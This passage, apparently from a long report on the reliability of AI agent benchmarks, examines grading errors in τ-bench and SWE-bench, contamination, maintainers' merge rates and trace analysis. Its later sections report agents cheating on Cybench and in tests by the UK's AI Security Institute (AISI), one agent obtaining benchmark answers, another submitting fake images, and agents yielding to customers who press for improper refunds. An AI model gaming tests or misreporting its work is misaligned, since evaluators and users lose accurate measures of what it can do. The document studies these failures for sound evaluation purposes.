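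*τ-bench* can also record a failure because its grader never ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this error on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *τ-bench* grades a conversation only when it formally ends, usually because the simulated customer ends it. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before that happened, and HAL recorded those runs as failures. Only 51% of this scaffold's runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for a scaffold written for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold appeared to be 13 percentage points worse on the 41 tasks that require using the database. When Liu graded the ungraded runs, its success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

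Most of that gain, however, came from tasks that count as passed even if the database is left unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the scaffold's success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is better evidence of work that HAL had missed, because the agent's own actions include the required change in all 23 additional passes. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the old scores in place.

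### Repairing τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, released *τ-Bench Verified*, a corrected version of the airline and retail tasks. HAL's page on the original airline benchmark now carries a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or instructions, and a second HAL page has only the other 26, as a cleaner test. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, released *τ³-Bench*, with corrections from Amazon's audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Future AGI, which sells tools for testing agents, says there were more than 75 corrections.

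These repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. The March release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old conversations, 77 changed grade, some to pass and others to fail, and two models swapped places in the ranking. Re-grading can also introduce errors. For four sets of telecom conversations, the re-grading program failed to recreate the tools that the simulated customer had used. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, although the program reported no error.

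Even with a better answer key, a grader that checks only the database will pass an agent that does nothing when the correct outcome is an unchanged database. To distinguish a well-reasoned refusal from silence, the grader would also need to check what the agent looked up or told the customer.

Repairing a task can change how hard it is, as happened with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work from a computer's command line. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents it retested scored higher, and Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gained 12.1%. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the instruction and the test had not matched in 16 of the 28 tasks. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had already repaired some of these tasks, usually by adding the test's requirement to the instruction. Terminal-Bench's developers more often relaxed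 the test to accept any correct solution, because a more explicit instruction reveals part of the answer.

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds to the original card or a gift card, but the answer key accepts only the original card. The evaluator could tell the agent to use the original card, or change the key to accept either. If the evaluator tells the agent which card to use, the agent no longer has to work out which payment methods the policy allows.

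### Tests that are too weak

SWE-bench became the best-known coding benchmark for agents. Each task gives the agent a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the project's own tests grade it. Three flaws can distort the scores, though not all in the same direction.

| Flaw | Effect on scores | Where to look for it |
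|---|---|---|
| Tests too weak | too high | patches that passed |
| Tests too strict | too low | patches that failed |
| Contamination, meaning that the model saw the solution in training | too high as a measure of ability | what the model can recall |

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional tests and running them on patches that had already passed. If an agent's patch and the human-written patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing values in two columns of data, *x* and *y*. The original test removed values from both columns in the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and reported an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when a value was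 missing from *x* alone.

In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for OpenAI, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches across 26 tasks. Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads test results from the log, because it had misread other text as part of some test names. The repaired program exposed 79 wrong patches, two of which the new tests had also exposed, so the two corrections affected 169 patches in total.

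After these corrections, 11 leaderboard entries (24.4%) changed rank. Zhu describes this as a 24% change in the top 50 and attributes it to the added tests. But the percentage implies about 45 entries, and nearly half of the wrong patches were found only with the repaired program. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, 18 entries (40.9%) changed rank.

The scores moved much less. If the 169 wrong patches came from 45 entries, each entry lost fewer than four on average, or less than one percentage point on 500 tasks. Amazon's agent had been first and devlo second, and they ended up tied. Small corrections can change the ranks when many entries have similar scores, so the result is a better reason to ignore narrow leads than to distrust the scores as a whole. The count of wrong patches is a minimum, because the new tests can't have found every error, and a project's maintainers may reject a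 patch for reasons that no test covers.

### Tests that are too strict and solutions the model has seen

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

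They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail that wasn't in the task description. For example, one test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the bug report, so a patch that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior beyond what the task described. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

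The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit was also much better suited to finding strict tests than weak ones. A weak test lets wrong patches pass, so the task may look solved and be left out of a sample of frequent failures.

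OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. One judge model assessed how much they revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini quoted the task description and the exact change to the code.

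A contaminated pass violates task validity, because the model may have succeeded from memory without the ability to solve the problem. It isn't a grading error, since the patch may work perfectly. The probe doesn't measure how many points contamination added to each model's score, but memory can help more when tests are strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A model that had never seen that release would probably have failed, even if it was better at programming.

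OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The new audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

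The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The problems included tests that were too strict or too weak, and instructions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number may be higher.

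A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passed tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. These passes may come from weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memorized solutions. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. The audit therefore can't provide a simple correction that raises or lowers every model's score.

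### What remains in use

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still lists the benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels it "Flawed". Epoch runs the 484 tasks that work reliably on its own systems. Ganhotra notes that AI companies also kept reporting scores with known problems. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar warning about several versions of SWE-bench.

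Companies increasingly report results on private benchmarks, which are harder for models to memorize, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the tasks were or how it had vetted them. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI published what share of the tasks were broken but not which ones, so anyone calculating that second score has to repeat the audit.

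## Would the people who asked for the work accept it?

Even a test suite without SWE-bench's flaws checks only what its developers thought to test. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Their acceptance is a stricter standard than passing the tests, and usually closer to what the person who requested the work wanted.

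The choice of judge matters. A customer would accept a \$400 refund for a \$40 kettle, so the right judge of the shop's agent is someone responsible for both the customer's problem and the shop's money.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches into their projects' code. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

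The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The newest of these models dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. METR counted every patch that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, which seems reasonable because when the maintainers looked at 31 such patches from 27 tasks, they found valid ones for only one task.

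On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, after an adjustment for noise in the reviews. METR made the adjustment because maintainers can disagree about what good code looks like. It included 47 human-written patches that the projects really had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers accept 34 of its patches. METR divides the agent's merge rate by the human one:

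$$\frac{0.34}{0.68}=0.50$$

The human patches all pass the tests, so the automated score stays at 60% and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 10. In METR's data, the adjustment reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Those figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

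Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good patches $q$ in the example would satisfy $0.68q+0.10(1-q)=0.34$, which gives 41% instead of 50%. The error could also go the other way, because the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

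The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%, which by itself would allow a gap of 16 to 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap is clearly real, but the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than it looks.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality (such as verbose code or a style that didn't fit the project), for breaking other code, and for not solving the problem at all. The last reason is the most serious, because these patches had passed tests meant to check whether they solved the problem.

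The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality, so the automated score rose but the merge rate hardly did. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were nearly equal on the tests, with 61 and 60 passing patches, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

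Many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and tried counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about two thirds remained.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's own. METR also found that merge rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

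METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and submits an improved version. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study shows how much a test score overstates the share of first drafts that a project could use.

### The earlier study of 18 tasks

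METR's *Research Update*, an earlier, smaller study from August 2025, tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, and none was ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four also had problems with documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

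Zero out of four is weak evidence of a merge rate near zero. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The reviewers also applied a stricter standard than those in the later study, since they counted missing tests against the agent. The patches were much larger too, with the human versions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

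The tasks came from an early-2025 experiment in which METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. That slowdown is less surprising if a patch that passes every test still takes a third of the original time to repair, and if someone first has to read it to find the problems.

### What a reasonable client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard beyond software, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and each includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200.

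Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Across all the agents, 46% of the submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. A submission could have more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

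Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested whether AI could do its staff's work. The test had 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That score doesn't show whether anyone could use the results. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the newer models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

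A human evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so having three people judge each of the 230 projects in the private test set would take about 131 hours per agent. Language models can't yet replace human judges. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations behind the index, tried automated judges in 2026. These ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

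The index has several biases, which don't all push in the same direction:

- It excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so customer service is not included at all. An agent that does well on the index may be poor at finding out what a client wants.
- The evaluators know which work is the professional's. METR's maintainers had to guess.
- Twenty minutes, the most an evaluator should spend, may be too short to find a hidden flaw in work that took a professional several days. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell.
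- The standard ignores price. Some clients would accept a rougher logo for \$2 instead of paying \$200 for a better one.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because agreement is likely when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree about 94% of the time. The same figure would be much stronger evidence today, because at a success rate of around 40%, agreement by chance would be only about 52%.

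Agents have improved a lot on this index. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, with help from a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. METR's agents had no such reviewer. Fable 5 could also spend up to \$150 per project, compared with \$50 for the other models. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better scaffolds and larger budgets explain some of the rise since 2025, but the source of the improvement doesn't matter to someone who wants a finished project.

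### Writing a maintainer's judgment down in advance

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, also tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch, but no maintainer looks at the agents' patches. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would be enough for a maintainer to refuse the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

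Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect it. A language model can also adapt the benchmark's tests to the names an agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail just because a function has a different name.

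One task is to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, so no test of the program's current behavior would catch this. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there, so the patch fails a blocker.

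Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix it in both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

That score is not a merge rate. A patch that clears the blockers can earn at most full marks, so Fable 5.2 must have cleared them in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If those patches earned 80% of the available marks on average, Fable 5.2 cleared the blockers in 61% of its attempts.

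Writing the criteria in advance moves most of the human work to the start. At 40 hours per task, the original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of developers' time, as much as judging about 46 agents on the Remote Labor Index. After that, testing another agent requires little human work. But the criteria are only a prediction of what maintainers would decide, and an agent may write something that nobody anticipated. To reduce that risk, the task writers tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions and checked that valid alternatives didn't fail. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. This result would be more convincing if maintainers reviewed a sample of the graded patches without knowing the scores, as in METR's study.

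Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition also has a conflict of interest, since it sells coding agents and ranks its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the new model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score.

On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 on, also fell, from 44.2% to 17.7%, so SWE-2's lead over it stayed at about six points. Cognition's additional training therefore seems to have helped on both versions, which makes it less likely that SWE-2 was simply tuned to the old test. Cognition also published a result that was bad for its own product. It still has a conflict of interest, but these two facts make crude favoritism less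 likely.

Acceptance doesn't guarantee that work is correct either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle problems in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability. Evaluators need both tests and maintainers' judgment, because maintainers notice awkward code that tests miss but can approve a mistake that a good test would catch.

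### More code, fewer extra releases

An accepted patch is only part of a product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a release takes 28 days, 10 for writing code and 18 for everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing the product. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 10 days become 3.6 and the release takes 21.6 days. The team can then publish 30% more releases a year, although its coding speed has risen by 180%. (The numbers are chosen to match, so they show that the two findings are compatible, not that this is the cause.)

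*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) seems more encouraging. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

These results are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. The number of pull requests measures activity, as do the coding measures that rose sharply in the first study, and a team can produce twice as many pull requests without releasing twice as many products. Since the company had made output a target, some developers may also have split their work into smaller requests.

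A steady reversal rate is good news, but it's a much weaker test than a maintainer's approval. If a team reversed 2 of 100 changes before and reverses 4 of 200 now, the rate is the same but the number of reversals has doubled. A team may also keep a clumsy or useless change because removing it isn't worth the trouble, or fix it with another pull request, which counts as more output.

The low reversal rate is also compatible with METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. METR's agents submitted their first drafts without human help. A developer at a company can correct an agent's draft or discard it before proposing a change, and colleagues can ask for more corrections before they merge it. The reversal rate covers only merged changes, so it can be low even if many of the agent's first drafts were unacceptable.

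## What do execution traces show that a pass rate hides?

A test suite, a database check and a maintainer's review all judge what an agent leaves behind. The trace records how the agent got there. Suppose Ana Ruiz tells the shop that her \$40 kettle arrived broken, and the agent's run goes like this:

| Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Read the refund policy and ask the customer to confirm before any refund; stop after 30 steps |
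| Step 1 | The agent searches for "A. Ruiz" and gets two customers, Ana and Anna |
| Step 2 | It calls the refund tool for a kettle on Anna's account; the tool returns an error, because Anna has already had a refund |
| Step 3 | It opens Ana's account and finds her kettle |
| Step 4 | It calls the refund tool for Ana's order, and the tool returns \$40 to her card |
| Final message | The agent tells Ana that it checked the policy and refunded her |
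| Grading | The database matches the answer key, so the run passes |

The pass is correct, since Ana got her money and nothing else changed. But the agent also tried to refund the wrong customer, Anna, and the attempt failed only because her refund had already gone through. The agent didn't ask Ana to confirm and never opened the policy it said it had checked.

An incomplete record would hide all of this. If the shop logged only successful tool calls, the attempt on Anna's account would be missing. Without the instructions, a reader wouldn't know that the agent had to ask for confirmation. A full trace therefore needs the instructions, the available tools and limits, the starting state of the database, every model output and tool result (including errors), the reason the run ended, and the submission. Kirgis and colleagues add the grader's input, criteria and decision, because the grader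 may be at fault. The instructions can be hard to reconstruct, since the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply some of them.

### From a question to a measurement

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding first what the traces are supposed to test. An evaluator may want to know whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, whether that ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The question determines how much evidence is necessary. If the shop wants to know whether its agent ever tries to refund the wrong customer, a few confirmed cases are enough. The search should then flag too many traces rather than too few, because a person can check each one. But if it wants to know whether asking for confirmation makes success more likely, both missed cases and false alarms can bias the answer.

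The next step is to check that the traces contain enough information to answer the question. An evaluator needs the full instructions to tell whether a shortcut broke the rules, and the outcome of each run to relate a behavior to success. Kirgis and colleagues report that missing information like this often prevents an analysis.

Evaluators then need a written rule for labeling the traces. They start with a broad question, read some transcripts, and narrow the question until it has clear conditions. "Did the agent confuse customers?" might become "Did the agent try to change data on an account that doesn't belong to the customer in the conversation?" A language model can apply the rule to thousands of traces. People should check the model's labels on a sample they didn't use to write the rule, and report measures such as precision and recall.

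The last step is to relate the labels to outcomes. Evaluators first count how common a label is among passed and failed runs. If agents take a certain shortcut only in runs that fail anyway, it can't have inflated the pass rate. To see how strongly a behavior is associated with success, evaluators can calculate a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{label present})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{label absent})}$$

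A ratio of 2 means that runs with the label succeed twice as often as runs without it, but it doesn't show that the behavior caused the success. Kirgis and colleagues recommend controlling for differences between models and tasks when there is enough data, and they advise against causal claims without an experiment.

### Traces from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about \$40,000. A language model then searched 2,184 of the traces, from four benchmarks, for behaviors such as ignored instructions and recovery from errors. People who checked samples of its labels from three benchmarks agreed with 87% to 100% of them.

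| Benchmark | Label | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | at least one tool error | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | broke an explicit instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| AssistantBench (research on the web) | blocked by the environment, such as a crashed browser | 56.4% | 2.3% |

Nearly every SciCode run had a tool error, so counting tool errors there wouldn't help predict success, which for this benchmark means solving any part of the task. On AssistantBench, obstacles in the environment were about 24 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, mostly because of how the researchers defined the label. They applied it only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that obstacles are a major cause of failure.

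Recovery from errors is also associated with success, but it may not be the cause. On CORE-Bench, agents succeeded in 28.8% of runs in which they recovered from a failed file search and in 9.7% of other runs, a risk ratio of 3.0. Stronger models may recover more often and also succeed more often for other reasons, which could explain some of the difference. When the researchers pooled three benchmarks and controlled for model and task, the odds of success were still 58% higher in runs with a recovery. To establish cause, they would have had to restart runs from the point of failure with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

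Some of the most useful findings required no statistics. The researchers had spent about \$1,000 testing an agent from *τ-bench*'s official code. The agent learns from a file of example conversations. When they analyzed the traces, they found that this file contained tasks from the test itself, so they threw out the results. Without the traces, they might have published inflated scores.

The same agent's traces contained expensive mistakes. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as its model, it paid a customer \$200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed \$100. With Claude Opus 4.1, it charged \$2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was \$1,000. The leaked examples make the agent's scores meaningless, but they don't explain these errors.

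Traces also revealed that some scores were too high and others too low. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent obtained the benchmark's answers. In other cases, agents lost points because of conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if an agent couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold's were to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

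### Half the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, using runs by 13 models. To develop their labeling rule, they started with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read failed runs and judged whether each one deserved to fail. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

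Researchers found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. When they excluded these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The rise looks like strong evidence of hidden ability, but some arithmetic shows where it comes from. The average pass^5 on the excluded tasks must have been

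$$\frac{50\times 20.8\%-25\times 40.0\%}{25}=1.6\%$$

Agents almost never solved these tasks five times in a row, so excluding any 25 tasks this hard would have roughly doubled the average, even if nothing was wrong with them. The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from what the researchers found when they read them, not from the size of the rise.

An independent audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon supports these findings. They had flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. If both teams had chosen tasks at random, about 12 would have overlapped. Both may have paid more attention to tasks that agents kept failing, which would explain some of the overlap, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own.

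A more cautious correction would exclude only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged. The 25 tasks excluded in the earlier correction contributed the equivalent of 0.4 solved tasks to the original average, so the 30 tasks remaining here must contribute between 10.0 and 10.4. Their average pass^5 is therefore between 33% and 35%. About two thirds of the rise remains even when the disputed tasks are kept in.

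The agents' score on a repaired benchmark is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test missed nearly half of the agents' capability, but that is right only if the faulty tasks, once repaired, would be as easy as the other 25. If agents scored a pass^5 of 20% on the repaired tasks, the average over all 50 would be 30%. The labeling rule applied only to failed runs, so the audit couldn't find tasks that agents pass too easily, such as those they can pass by doing nothing.

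### Same score, different failures

The airline traces also showed that agents with similar scores can fail for different reasons. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had about the same pass^5.

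*τ-bench* counts it as a failure when an agent gives in to a customer who isn't owed a refund, but such an agent may do worse in real use than its score suggests. Suppose two agents each fail 10 of 25 refund tasks. One fails mostly by refusing refunds that customers are owed, and the other by paying anyone who asks twice. The shop can make up for a wrong refusal when the customer complains, but customers who receive money they aren't owed won't complain. As customers learn that asking twice works, more of them will do it, and the second agent's failure rate could become much higher than it was in the test.

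The fourfold difference comes from only 13 tasks, so it is probably imprecise. It is still a good reason to measure resistance to pressure separately before customers use either model.

### Passes that agents didn't earn

A pass is unearned if the agent used a shortcut that avoided the ability under test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how common unearned passes are on Cybench, a benchmark of computer security puzzles. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, had 22 models attempt 23 puzzles each and audited every trace with language models, pattern-matching software and human review.

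The models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but only 132 attempts (26.1%) were passes with no sign of cheating. All but one model cheated at least once.

The audit separated models that the pass rate could not. Three of them passed 19 of the 23 puzzles:

| Model | Passed | Passed without cheating | Passed without cheating, when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
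| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |

From the third column, a reader might conclude that GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as good at these puzzles as Claude Opus 4.8. The last column suggests otherwise. When the researchers added an instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, Opus 4.8 solved 20 without cheating. Its earlier count of 8 reflected how it had chosen to work, not the limit of its ability. (Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction and estimate that chance alone can change a result by about four puzzles. The rise from 8 to 20 is far larger than that, but the gap between 20 and 17 is not.)

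The same is true of the average. Models passed 36.0% of their attempts without cheating when given the instruction, and 34.4% when given a sterner version that threatened automatic failure. So 26.1% probably understates what the models could do, while 41.5% overstates it. Any sign of cheating also disqualified a pass, even if the agent might have solved the puzzle without cheating.

"Cheating" may be too strong a word for the original runs, because nothing in those instructions ruled out the shortcuts. That matters for judging the models' honesty, but the passes were unearned either way because the agent bypassed the tested skill. Stricter instructions reduced unearned passes from 78 to 30 and then to 11, but eight models still had at least one under the strictest version.

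Rates from elsewhere are harder to compare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks a stated rule or goes outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

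In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model's developer does not reliably predict its rate, since Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%.

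Subtracting these rates from a model's score on another benchmark would be a mistake, because they include runs that cheated and failed, and they depend on how many opportunities to cheat the scenarios offer. But the rates vary so widely across models that evaluators can't assume unearned passes inflate all scores equally. To compare two models, they have to inspect the traces of both.

### Reports of work that never happened

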